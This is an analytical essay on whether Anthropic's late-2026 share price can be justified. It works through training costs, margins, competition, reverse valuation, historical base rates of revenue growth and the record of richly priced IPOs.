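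Galileo Research (2026), a research site, summarises financial projections that leaked to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI expected no positive free cash flow until after 2030 and expected to spend $121 billion on training in 2028 alone. Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion a year. That already looks too low, because in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending about $29 billion a year on computing for purposes other than serving customers, although some of that was not for training. OpenAI's projection may be just as unreliable, and could be too high or too low.

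### Training as an investment or a running cost

The same summary says that both companies would be close to an operating profit if they did not have to pay for training. Whether that is reassuring depends on what they gain from the training.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion this year training a model. Next year the model brings in $5 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, leaving $4 billion, twice its training cost. But if the developer also spends $6 billion next year on a successor, it reports a $2 billion loss. People who regard training as an investment say that AI developers' losses are mostly of this kind, and that profits will appear once spending on new models stops growing so fast. Campbell Hutcheson, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Shao that the most advanced models can sell at premium prices and help make other models cheaper to train and run. Because revenue often jumps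 when a model reaches a new level of ability, it can be rational to overpay for computing power to get there first.

The main argument for treating training as a running cost is that models age quickly. Kedrosky reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Spending that has to be repeated that often hardly counts as a long-term investment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. It therefore can't easily stop spending on research.

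The 80% figure overstates the case a little. Customers often switch to a new model because it is available, and many would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better had come along. OpenAI's experience is a better guide to what happens when a new model disappoints. After the poor reception of GPT-6.2, its run-rate stopped growing but did not fall, at least over two months. Training seems to both bring in new revenue and protect existing revenue, but no developer's accounts separate the two.

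Spreading computing costs over time raises reported profit while spending is rising, but makes no difference when spending is steady. If Anthropic had spread each quarter's non-serving computing costs evenly over that quarter and the next, and its gross margin was also 85% in the second quarter, its adjusted operating margin in the third would have been about 25% instead of 15%. Until a developer shows that it can cut training without losing customers, investors are safer counting the full cost of training every year.

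### Falling prices and rival models

A high gross margin leaves room for price cuts, but the cuts come almost entirely out of profit. For every $100 of revenue, a developer with Anthropic's adjusted results spends $15 serving customers and $70 on everything else, leaving $15 of profit. If it cut prices by 15% and usage did not change, that profit would disappear. Usage would have to rise by more than a fifth to restore it, because the same amount of work would contribute $70 to other costs and profit instead of $85.

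Until the spring of 2026, serving costs fell fast enough to more than make up for lower prices. Galileo Research cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on serving customers rose from 38% to over 70% while its run-rate grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. This means the cost of serving a dollar of sales fell from 62 cents to less than 30. At a gross margin of 85%, that cost would be only 15 cents, so further savings of the same size would be impossible. If prices continue to fall, profit will have to come from more usage or from slower growth in training and staff costs.

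Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. A falling price per token doesn't necessarily mean that customers pay less for a finished job. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that work costs the least when it is done with the most expensive tokens. A model that costs three times as much per token is cheaper if it finishes a task with a quarter of the tokens, or if nobody has to correct the result. This gives a developer some protection from price cuts while its model is the best.

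Open-weight models limit how long that protection lasts. Anyone can download and run such a model, so many companies can sell access to the same one, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. A developer can charge a premium only for work that open-weight models can't yet do well enough. Kedrosky expects premium prices to decline sharply as models become more alike. He notes that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use, so any change in price affects them immediately.

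Competition between the leading developers has had more visible effects. OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Augment Pulse. Its growth rose from about 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third, while Anthropic's slowed. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slowdown on a weak run of models and OpenAI's impressive release, Astra, though he also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. By November, OpenAI was flat and Anthropic was growing again.

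These reversals suggest that many customers can move much of their spending within weeks. In the simplest case, a programmer only has to change which model a piece of software calls. Moving is harder for a company that has connected an AI agent to its records, tested it on its own work and had its security staff approve it. Anthropic's case for lasting margins depends on having more customers that would find it hard to move, but revenue figures do not separate them from those that can move easily.

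### Whether customers stay and what they gain

Retention figures are the nearest substitute. PitchBook gives OpenAI's retention of business customers as 88%, and says investors in software companies look for net revenue retention above 120%. The two numbers may not be comparable. If 88 of 100 customers stay and each spends 40% more, customer retention is 88% but net revenue retention is 123%. Among OpenAI's individual subscribers, 41% leave within a year. At that rate the average subscription lasts about two and a half years, so OpenAI must keep finding new subscribers to stop the total from falling.

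Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% is far above any normal benchmark. But it compares customers' spending with what they spent in a year when most of them were just starting, so it will fall steeply even if nobody leaves. It is also weak evidence of how customers will respond once their finance departments review a bill that has grown ninefold. Spending by customers who have already been through that review will be more useful evidence.

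A business that spends more on AI each month probably believes it is gaining something, but it could also be experimenting or following competitors. *The GenAI Divide*, a mid-2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, is the best-known attempt to measure gains directly, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, based on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior managers. It counted a specialised AI tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

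Critics objected to the small sample, the reliance on what managers said and the short time allowed for benefits to appear. The headline number was also misleading, because only about 20% of the organisations had piloted a specialised tool and 5% had succeeded with one, so roughly a quarter of the pilots worked. The report's own success rate for general-purpose chatbots was about 40%. The research also ended before coding agents improved in late 2025 and drove much of the following year's growth, so it is poor evidence about what customers were buying in late 2026.

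Large gains for customers would still not guarantee large profits for AI developers. Lorica notes that Anthropic's prospectus cites more than $40 trillion a year of economic value from knowledge workers, and that this figure is very different from the revenue available to companies selling models. If an AI agent saves a firm $1 million a year and only one developer can supply it, that developer can charge a large part of the saving. If three developers and an open-weight model can all do the job, the firm will pay little more than the cost of the computing and keep most of the $1 million.

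## Working out the growth a price requires

Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December 2026, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). Two weeks earlier, buyers in the company's first public share offering had paid $83. To judge whether the later price makes sense, an investor could forecast Anthropic's profits for many years and work out what they are worth today. A reverse valuation instead starts from the market price and solves for the revenue and profit that would justify it. The investor can then compare these with what the company earns now.

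### From a price to a revenue figure

Suppose investors pay $2 trillion for a company, require a return of 10% a year and expect no payments for ten years. At 10%, $1 grows to $2.59 in ten years, so the company must be worth $5.2 trillion by then for the investors to earn their return. Its growth will presumably have slowed, and its P/E will have fallen to a level normal for a mature company. At a P/E of 14.4, a value of $5.2 trillion requires a profit of $360 billion a year. If the company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs revenue of $1.2 trillion. In general:

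**revenue required = market value × (1 + cost of capital)^years / (final P/E × profit margin)**

Damodaran did this calculation for Anthropic in August 2026, when the rumoured price for its offering was $2 trillion. Assuming a 10% cost of capital and a 30% margin, he concluded in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* that the company would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matured in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. A final P/E of 14.4 reproduces both results. The steady-growth formula gives the same P/E for a company that has a 10% cost of capital, grows 4% a year and earns 30% on new investment.

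Each extra year of waiting adds 10% to the revenue that the company must eventually reach.

### Anthropic's market value in December 2026

Published figures for Anthropic's market value differ widely even at the same share price, because they are based on different share counts. The shares closed their first day of trading at about $97. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Dividing each value by the share price gives about 18 billion shares for the first and about 13 billion for the second. The value of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) also implies about 13 billion shares, while the value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer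 price in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) implies 18 billion.

The higher number, 18 billion, is probably the fully diluted count, which includes shares that the company has promised to staff and others but not yet issued. The finance writer Phalippou (2026) notes in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that Anthropic stated its own target value on that basis. It is the better figure to use because today's buyers will have to share the profits of 2036 with those future shareholders. According to Forlini, the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which makes Anthropic worth roughly $2.2 trillion with 18 billion shares, or about $1.6 trillion with 13 billion.

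The price has also swung widely. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, only about 6% of the total, so trading in a small part of the company sets the value of all of it. 快科技 gives this as one reason for the swings. The price rose 64% in six trading days from a low of $73.85 on 25 November. On Damodaran's assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue of $1.3 trillion in ten years to justify the higher price, up from $0.8 trillion at the low. News in those six days probably didn't improve the company's prospects for 2036 by that much.

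### The growth this requires

A price of $2.2 trillion requires Anthropic to have annual revenue of about $1.3 trillion and a profit of about $390 billion in ten years. Its revenue was about $35 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, so it would have to grow 43% a year. The required rate is 34% from a more up-to-date base of $68 billion, which is four times the third quarter's revenue, and still 32% from October's run-rate of $81 billion.

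Small errors in the starting revenue barely change the required growth. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its usage rules, and that the company cut them off in August and September. Taking 6% off the $68 billion raises the required growth by about one percentage point.

The other assumptions matter more. In the table below, each row after the first changes one of them and keeps the rest as they are in the first row.

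| Assumption | Revenue required | Yearly growth from $35 billion | Yearly growth from $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, 10% cost of capital, 30% margin, final P/E of 14.4 | $1.3 trillion | 43% | 34% |
| 20% margin | $2.0 trillion | 49% | 40% |
| 10% margin | $3.9 trillion | 60% | 50% |
| Fifteen years | $2.1 trillion | 31% | 26% |
| 8% cost of capital | $1.1 trillion | 41% | 32% |
| 12% cost of capital | $1.6 trillion | 46% | 37% |
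| Final P/E of 25 | $0.75 trillion | 36% | 27% |

The profit margin is the most important of these, and the least certain. Even Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was only 15% before tax, so a 30% margin after tax assumes a large improvement. A margin that high is possible, since Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last financial year, a margin of 56%, according to Fortune (2026). But Nvidia had far less competition for its best chips than Anthropic has for its models.

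A buyer can check well before 2036 whether the company is on course. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* (Wang, 2026) reported in August, citing sources, that Anthropic was projecting revenue in that range for 2028. If it gets there, it will need growth of about 27% a year to reach $1.3 trillion in 2036. If its 2028 revenue is only $130 billion, it will need 33% a year.

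Growth in revenue also understates the growth in use that Anthropic needs. Armstrong reports that Anthropic says each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If customers paid 25% less per task each year, the number of tasks would have to grow 79% a year for revenue to grow 34% a year. After ten years, customers would be running about 340 times as many tasks as now. The real number could be much lower if customers switch to longer and more valuable tasks, which cost more.

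### New shares and cash

The formula leaves out any shares the company issues and any cash it earns or consumes before 2036. New shares dilute existing owners, which raises the revenue required. If the number of shares grew 3% a year, Anthropic would need revenue of about $1.75 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion.

Paying staff in shares won't cause that much dilution at the current price, since at the third quarter's rate it costs only about 0.2% of the market value a year. Selling shares to raise money could, because the public offering and the private sale alongside it brought in $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes, or about 8% of the company's value at the offer price.

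Anthropic may hold around $250 billion in cash after the offering. If it never had to spend that cash, an investor could subtract it from the market value, and the revenue required would fall to about $1.15 trillion. But the company raised the money to pay for growth, so it will probably spend most of it long before 2036. Profits paid out to shareholders before then would also lower the requirement, though a company growing 34% a year is likely to reinvest nearly everything it earns.

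### Why published valuations range from $144 billion to $1.48 trillion

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in late October, three weeks before the offering. He expected revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital of 9.74%, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He also assumed that each extra $3 of yearly revenue would require $1 of investment, for a total investment of about $320 billion. His model includes the cash flows of the intervening years. The short formula ignores them but gives a similar value with his inputs, between $1.2 trillion and $1.6 trillion, depending on whether the margin is before or after tax.

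The offer price was therefore close to Damodaran's estimate, but the price on 4 December was almost 50% higher. If his other assumptions are right, the December price requires revenue of nearly $1.5 trillion in 2036, which is his best case. His worst case is $200 billion, about what Anthropic was projecting for 2028. In that case, the company would meet its plan for two years and then not grow for the next eight.

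New Constructs, a firm that sells research on shares, calculated that a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic would require revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035 (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). That is three times Damodaran's August figure for the same price. The two analyses require almost the same profit, $358 billion in New Constructs' and $360 billion in Damodaran's. The revenue figures differ because New Constructs assumed that Anthropic would keep 10% of its revenue as profit, while Damodaran assumed 30%.

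Some of the New Constructs assumptions are less extreme than they sound. Its $2 trillion case assumes Anthropic's revenue grows 1,000% in 2026, from $4.6 billion to about $51 billion. Anthropic had already booked $33 billion by the end of September, and a fourth quarter at October's run-rate would take it past the assumed total. The growth assumed for later years is harder to achieve, at 100% in 2027 and 56% a year from 2028 to 2035.

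New Constructs' lowest valuation of Anthropic, $144 billion, assumes that growth drops to 20% a year from 2028 while the margin rises to 20% over ten years. Anthropic would then earn $89 billion in 2035, about as much as Meta made over the past twelve months. Under the short formula, that profit would be worth about $540 billion today, nearly four times New Constructs' figure. So the firm must also have subtracted heavy losses and investment before 2035, or valued the business much less generously after that. The firm started from Anthropic's 2025 operating margin of −175%, but the margin was far higher by the second quarter of 2026. The firm's valuation rises to $1.1 trillion if growth is 36% a year instead of 20%.

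The disagreement about margins is about pricing power. New Constructs argues that open-source models make it hard for companies selling closed models to earn a profit. Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers*, an analysis for the research company Morningstar, expects Anthropic to keep earning more than its cost of capital for ten years. Khan cites Anthropic's research knowledge, its multi-year contracts for computing power and businesses' willingness to pay extra for the best model.

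Even if Khan is right, ten years may not be long enough. In the formula, all of the company's value comes from after year ten, and a final P/E of 14.4 assumes that new investment still earns 30% then. If competition has pushed that return down to the 10% cost of capital, the P/E would be 10, and Anthropic would need revenue of $1.9 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion.

Other analysts reach lower revenue targets by assuming a higher final P/E. Chan Ahn, quoted by the share-trading platform Webull, estimates that a $2 trillion value requires about $725 billion in revenue by 2036. Ahn assumes a 10% cost of capital, a free cash flow margin of 25% and a final value of 25 times free cash flow. With a 13% cost of capital, the figure is about $950 billion. But a company valued at 25 times its profits isn't mature. On the assumptions of the two-company example, a P/E of 25 corresponds to eight more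 years of 15% growth. Ahn's target is lower only because it assumes that investors in 2036 will pay for growth into the 2040s.

Cape Fear Advisors instead assumed a growth rate and calculated the return that a buyer at $2 trillion would earn. Its two cases differ only in next year's revenue. In both, revenue then grows at Alphabet's fastest ten-year pace since Alphabet's revenue was $60 billion.

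- If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the 5% or so available on US government bonds.
- If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

October's run-rate was already $81 billion, so the low case now means almost no growth over the following year. The high case is weak because it depends on a high final valuation. Its returns imply final revenue of about $880 billion, well short of Damodaran's $1.2 trillion, yet the buyer earns more than the 10% Damodaran required. Cape Fear Advisors valued that revenue at the price-to-sales ratios of Meta and Alphabet in October 2026, 6.66 and 8.36, which equal a P/E of 22 to 28 at a 30% margin. With a final P/E of 14.4, the same revenue would return less than 7% a year.

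### The objection that nobody can know the inputs

Phalippou thinks such exercises are close to worthless for a company like Anthropic. He argues that an analyst can make reasonable forecasts for an electricity company, but not for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, in an industry where the leader can change within months. Even if the arithmetic is perfect, the result depends almost entirely on inputs that nobody has good evidence for.

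Recent forecasts support him. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the investment firm Coatue estimated Anthropic's revenue for that year at $18 billion. Anthropic booked nearly twice that in nine months. It also reached Coatue's 2030 valuation about four years early, when its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing it at more than $2 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut* (2026). If a professional investor can be this wrong about the current year, a forecast for 2036 deserves little confidence.

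The objection is strongest against valuations like Damodaran's $1.48 trillion, which estimate what the company is worth. A reverse valuation claims less, because it takes the price as given and works out what a buyer has to believe. Phalippou does this himself when he calculates that a value of $1.4 trillion requires $56 billion in profit, at 25 times earnings, and $280 billion in revenue, at a 20% margin. But his calculation assumes Anthropic earns that revenue now. If investors have to wait ten years and require a return of 10% a year, the revenue needed rises to about $730 billion.

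A reverse valuation still needs assumptions about the margin, the final P/E and the cost of capital. Investors can use other companies' records to set rough limits on these, but not on Anthropic's revenue in 2036. Anyone deciding whether to buy can't leave out probabilities, because the decision implies some view of them.

A buyer need only think that good and bad outcomes average out to about $1.3 trillion, not that $1.3 trillion is the most likely outcome. If Damodaran's best and worst cases, $1.5 trillion and $0.2 trillion, were the only possibilities, and the margin were 30% in both, the offer price would be fair if the best case had a 54% chance. The price on 4 December would be fair if it had an 85% chance. An investor who can't forecast Anthropic's revenue might still judge that 85% is too high, or that the best case is too low.

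### Adding up the whole industry

Anthropic's price looks ordinary by one common test, the ratio of a company's value to its expected revenue. Wang reports that bankers preparing the offering compared the company with Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX. In August, Palantir's value was 53 times its expected revenue for 2026, and the other two were at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches October's run-rate, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, and its value on 4 December was about 41 times that. This suggests that investors were valuing Anthropic like similar companies, but it doesn't show whether all of them were too expensive.

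Damodaran therefore applied the reverse valuation to the whole industry. In August he put the combined value of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, counting only the AI part of companies with other businesses. Assuming an average margin of 20%, he found that they would need combined annual revenue of $5 trillion in ten years, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. With a 10% cost of capital, those results imply a final P/E of about 13. In November, Damodaran (2026) estimated in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that AI products and services were bringing in about $250 billion a year. To reach $5 trillion in ten years, that revenue would have to grow 35% a year, so the entire industry would have to grow about as fast as Anthropic.

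He said the $5 trillion was probably conservative, and later prices support that. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Adding Anthropic's $2.2 trillion brings the total to about $3.4 trillion, which leaves $1.6 trillion to cover SpaceX's AI business, the AI products of Alphabet and Microsoft, and hundreds of start-ups.

Each of these prices can look reasonable even when their total does not, because investors usually value one company at a time. Suppose everyone correctly expects customers to spend $3 trillion a year on AI in 2036, and five developers compete for the money. Investors in each developer expect it to win 30% of the market, a believable share for a leading company. That would bring in $900 billion a year, which justifies a price of $1.5 trillion under Damodaran's August assumptions. But the five expected shares add up to 150% of the market.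 Together the companies are priced at $7.5 trillion, while $3 trillion of revenue justifies only $5 trillion.

Damodaran calls this the big market delusion. In the investor Roger Montgomery's summary of his argument, overconfident founders and investors count the same market share several times over and then invest too much. Competition makes the mistake worse, because five strong rivals are unlikely to keep the 30% margin that each company's investors assumed. This is a good reason to use a lower margin for the industry than for its most successful company.

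Very large estimates of the market encourage the error. Anthropic told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's economic output, according to Fortune (2026). The $1.3 trillion that its share price requires is just over 4% of that, which sounds modest. Bankers estimated the potential market for SpaceX's AI business at $22 trillion, which Damodaran dismissed as fiction. The two estimates largely cover the same customers and the same work.

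High prices for several rivals don't prove that investors have made this mistake. If five developers each had a 20% chance of winning the whole market, each could have a high price and the total would still be right, although four of the five would eventually fail. The average shares that investors expect the companies to win must add up to no more than 100% of the market. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, but the total revenue that the prices require is a usable substitute.

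Whether $5 trillion is too much depends on how much work AI can take over or create. Anthropic's prospectus puts the yearly wages of the world's knowledge workers at $40 trillion, and $5 trillion is about an eighth of that. Current spending on AI products equals less than 1% of those wages. For spending to reach $5 trillion, it would have to grow twentyfold, and the sellers would have to keep a fifth of it as profit while competing with one another and with free models.

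## Comparing required growth with the historical record

To justify its early-December price, Anthropic needs to grow its revenue about 34% a year for ten years, starting from $68 billion. An investor can judge whether that is realistic by checking how often companies of a similar size have grown that fast for that long. Forecasters call this frequency a base rate.

### How to use a base rate

*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) distinguishes an inside view from an outside view. An investor taking the inside view studies the company itself, including its products and plans, while one taking the outside view asks what happened to other companies in the same position. People naturally prefer the inside view, which tends to make them too optimistic. In one experiment, private equity investors expected a return of almost 30% on a deal they were considering, but put the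 return on similar past deals at close to 20%. Of those who had forecast a higher return for the current deal than for the past ones, more than 80% lowered their forecast when given the chance to revise it.

To find a base rate, an investor picks a group of past companies, keeps those that started with similar inflation-adjusted revenue, and counts how many reached the required growth rate over the same number of years. A narrower group resembles the company being assessed more closely but contains fewer cases.

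Companies that start larger are much less likely to grow fast. *A world of accelerating growth* (Chong, 2022) gives the book's ten-year figures, which cover the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value since 1950. Of those that began with less than $325 million of revenue in 2015 dollars, 18.1% grew by more than 20% a year. The share was 3.0% for companies that began with $1.25 billion to $2 billion, and zero for those that began with $50 billion. Anthropic belonged with the smallest companies as recently as 2024, when its revenue was $386 million. Its current $68 billion is worth a little under $50 billion in 2015 dollars. The comparison should use the current figure, because buyers are paying for growth from that level.

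The book also gives a formula for combining the two views. Applied to growth, it becomes:

**forecast growth = group average + shrinkage factor × (company's own growth − group average)**

The shrinkage factor runs from 0, where a company's past growth doesn't help predict its future growth, to 1, where growth is expected to continue at the same rate. For example, if a company doubled its revenue last year and similar companies average 6% growth, a factor of 0.3 gives a forecast of 34% growth. Anthropic's price therefore makes sense only if a good part of its recent growth rate persists, on average, for ten years.

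### How long fast growth lasts

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) measured growth at US-listed companies from 1951 to 1998, covering about 2,900 companies in an average year. It calculated growth per share and assumed that investors reinvested their dividends. Large companies here are roughly the top fifth by market value.

| Yearly growth over ten years | Middle company | Fastest 10% grew at least | Fastest 2% grew at least |
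|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, all companies | 10.2% | 18.0% | 27.6% |
| Sales, large companies | 10.7% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| Profit, all companies | 9.7% | 20.4% | 33.4% |
| Profit, large companies | 9.3% | 16.6% | 23.8% |

Anthropic's 34% is higher than every figure in the table, and those figures make the past look better than it was. They include reinvested dividends, which add about 2.5 percentage points for a typical company, and they are not adjusted for inflation, which averaged 4% a year. They also leave out the more than half of companies that disappeared within the ten years.

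Investors have often paid for more growth than companies went on to deliver. Chan and colleagues calculated that a company with a P/E of 100 needs profit growth of 29.2% a year for ten years if its buyers are to earn 10% a year and its P/E falls to 20 by the end. Only about 5% of companies had grown that fast. At the end of 1999, shares with P/Es that high made up about 12% of the US market's value.

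The same study tested whether fast growers stay fast. If growth were pure luck, a company would have an even chance of beating the median each year, and 3.1% of companies would beat it five years running. The actual share was 6.3% for sales growth and 3.0% for profit growth, so profit growth persisted no more than chance would predict. Technology companies did slightly better, at 8.5% for sales and 4.1% for profit. The hedge fund Verdad Capital later repeated the test with data from 1997 to 2021. Stockopedia reports that its five-year figure for sales was 5.9%, so the rise of the internet companies seems to have changed little.

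Sales growth probably lasts longer than profit growth because a company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or entering new markets, even as competitors reduce its profit. A high share price does little to identify the companies whose growth will last. Chen (2017), in *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?*, found that the cash flows of growth stocks did not grow substantially faster than those of cheaper shares.

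These results make lasting fast growth more believable for Anthropic's revenue than for its profit. But they are only a rough guide to so extreme a case, because the test checks only whether a company grows faster than the median. If the median is 10%, a company that grows 15% passes just as one that grows tenfold does.

### Base rates for OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, applied the method to forecasts from the AI boom. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. They compared this with 18,897 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a US company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion. Average growth was 7.0% a year, and no company reached 108%.

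Even if the comparison starts a year later, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 72.7% a year to rise from about $13 billion in 2025 to the projected $200 billion in 2030. No company that began with $6.5 billion or more had done that. Oracle expected its cloud revenue to rise from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year, which was also unprecedented for a business of that size. But Oracle's cloud business is one division of a larger company, and divisions may well grow faster than whole companies.

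Mauboussin and Callahan put OpenAI's original forecast about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. Growth that far above average would be practically impossible on a bell curve, but they point out that extreme growth is much more common in the real data than a bell curve allows. Growth without a precedent is still possible, and the usual rules of thumb for things that have never happened give it a chance below 0.1%. That figure may be too precise, because the 18,897 periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. One of these rules divides three by the number of cases, which gives 0.13% if each company is counted once.

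An investor should then revise the starting estimate as results come in. If OpenAI's sales stay flat through December, its 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion, 167% more than in 2025. Reaching $200 billion by 2030 would then take growth of 55% a year for four years. That is still very fast, but revenue grew faster in the first year than the plan required.

Anthropic is a bigger exception to the historical record. Its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion puts it in the same $2 billion to $5 billion group, and its 2026 revenue should be about $53 billion. If its revenue then stayed flat until 2030, it would still have grown by an average of 63% a year over the five years. Only about one company in a thousand has grown by 55% to 60% a year for that long.

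### The best runs of Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia

Buyers of Anthropic's shares are betting that the company is exceptional, so they may prefer to compare it with other exceptional companies. All three companies in the table grew faster when they were tiny, but those growth rates are no guide to a company with $68 billion of revenue. For Amazon and Alphabet, the table therefore shows the decade of fastest growth that began with annual revenue above $60 billion. The revenue figures come from the companies' annual reports.

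| Ten-year run | Revenue at start | Revenue at end | Yearly growth | Anthropic's revenue in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2014–2024 | $66 billion | $350 billion | 18% | $0.4 trillion |
| Amazon, 2012–2022 | $61 billion | $514 billion | 24% | $0.6 trillion |
| Nvidia, financial years 2016–2026 | $5 billion | $216 billion | 46% | $2.9 trillion |
| Required of Anthropic | $68 billion | $1.3 trillion | 34% | $1.3 trillion |

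If Anthropic grew as fast as Amazon did in its best decade, it would get less than halfway to the revenue it needs. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that someone who bought at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 6.4% to 8.8% a year if the third quarter's slowdown continued for a year and Anthropic then matched Amazon's best decade.

Amazon's growth also shows that base rates go out of date. The book's data ended in 2015. By then, no company had started from $50 billion and grown by more than 20% a year for ten years, but Amazon was already partway through doing so.

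Nvidia grew faster than Anthropic needs to, but from a much smaller base. Its last five years are a closer match. Revenue rose from $16.7 billion in the financial year ending January 2021 to $215.9 billion in the year ending January 2026, or 67% a year. That is not far below the 72.7% that looked impossible for OpenAI based on data ending in 2024. But Nvidia's growth is weak evidence that AI developers can grow as fast. Its customers bought the chips because they expected AI revenue to come later, so Nvidia's growth and the developers' growth would be part of the same boom.

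Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up to Mauboussin and Callahan's study, shows that companies whose value lies mainly in things like software and research can grow fast. But it also shows that most of the fastest growers of all time got there by buying other companies, so there are even fewer precedents for growth like Anthropic's, which has come from its own sales.

### New listings priced above 40 times sales

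The best-known historical warning concerns share prices rather than revenue. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who tracks US companies' first public share offerings, found that only 14 of the 4,110 between 1980 and 2024 were priced at more than 40 times yearly sales. Shao applies the finding to Anthropic. According to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026), 12 of the 14 did worse than the market over the next three years, and the average shortfall was 15.4 percentage points. Every group with a lower price relative to sales beat the market.

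The 4,110 companies include only those with at least $100 million of sales. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counts 9,343 listings of all sizes up to 2025. Prices above 40 times sales were common among small companies during the dot-com boom. At least half of the 370 technology companies that listed in 1999 ended their first day of trading priced at 43 times sales or more.

Fourteen companies are too few to give a reliable average. If one of them had returned 500 percentage points more, the group's average would have been 36 points higher. Published averages also differ. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, which also uses Ritter's data, puts the shortfall at 58.5 points and the average first-day rise at 94%, compared with Currency's 35% for the first-day rise. Carson Group may have sorted companies by their price at the end of the first day, which would include companies whose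 shares had already risen sharply.

Choosing a different group can even reverse the conclusion. The figures below are three-year returns from the end of the first day of trading. All except those in the last row come from Ritter (2025), *Initial Public Offerings*.

| Companies that Anthropic might resemble | Average return compared with the market |
|---|---|
| All new listings, 1980–2023 | 20.2 points worse |
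| Technology companies with over $100 million of sales, except those listed in 1999–2000 | 13.7 points better |
| The unprofitable companies among them | 11.1 points better |
| Larger companies priced above 40 times sales, 1980–2024 | 15.4 points worse |

Anthropic may not belong in the last row. Its offer price was about 42 times its past year's sales on the fully diluted share count. Ritter's price-to-sales tables usually count only shares already issued, and on that basis the ratio was about 31 at the offer price and still only about 36 at the end of the first day. Anthropic listed at an unusually high price relative to sales on either count, but the record of those 14 companies is not a forecast for it.

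Three years can also be too short a test. Ritter says in Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) that Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a public company before its great success. Google was worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004 and is worth more than $4 trillion now. Anthropic's buyers can't hope for a similar gain, because multiplying a value of $1.75 trillion by the same factor gives $250 trillion, about twice what the world produces in a year.

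### Why AI developers might keep breaking records

Every company in these studies sold something whose market eventually filled up. Adoption of a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve: it starts slowly, rises steeply, and levels off once most of the likely customers have the product. AI may be different if it keeps becoming able to do new kinds of work. You and Bye describe growth as a series of stacked S-curves and ask how many are still to come.

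They separate progress (better models) from diffusion (the spread of existing models to more people and tasks). Diffusion slows markedly after a few years. If revenue comes mainly from diffusion, AI developers will follow the usual path, which You and Bye sketch as tripling, then doubling, then growing 50% a year and finally 20% to 30%. But if each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep growing quickly as long as the models keep improving. More revenue also pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models.

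Signs of a slowdown have misled people before. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth had slowed since July 2025 from tenfold a year to sevenfold, which looked like the start of the usual slowdown. Anthropic's run-rate then grew ninefold between January and October.

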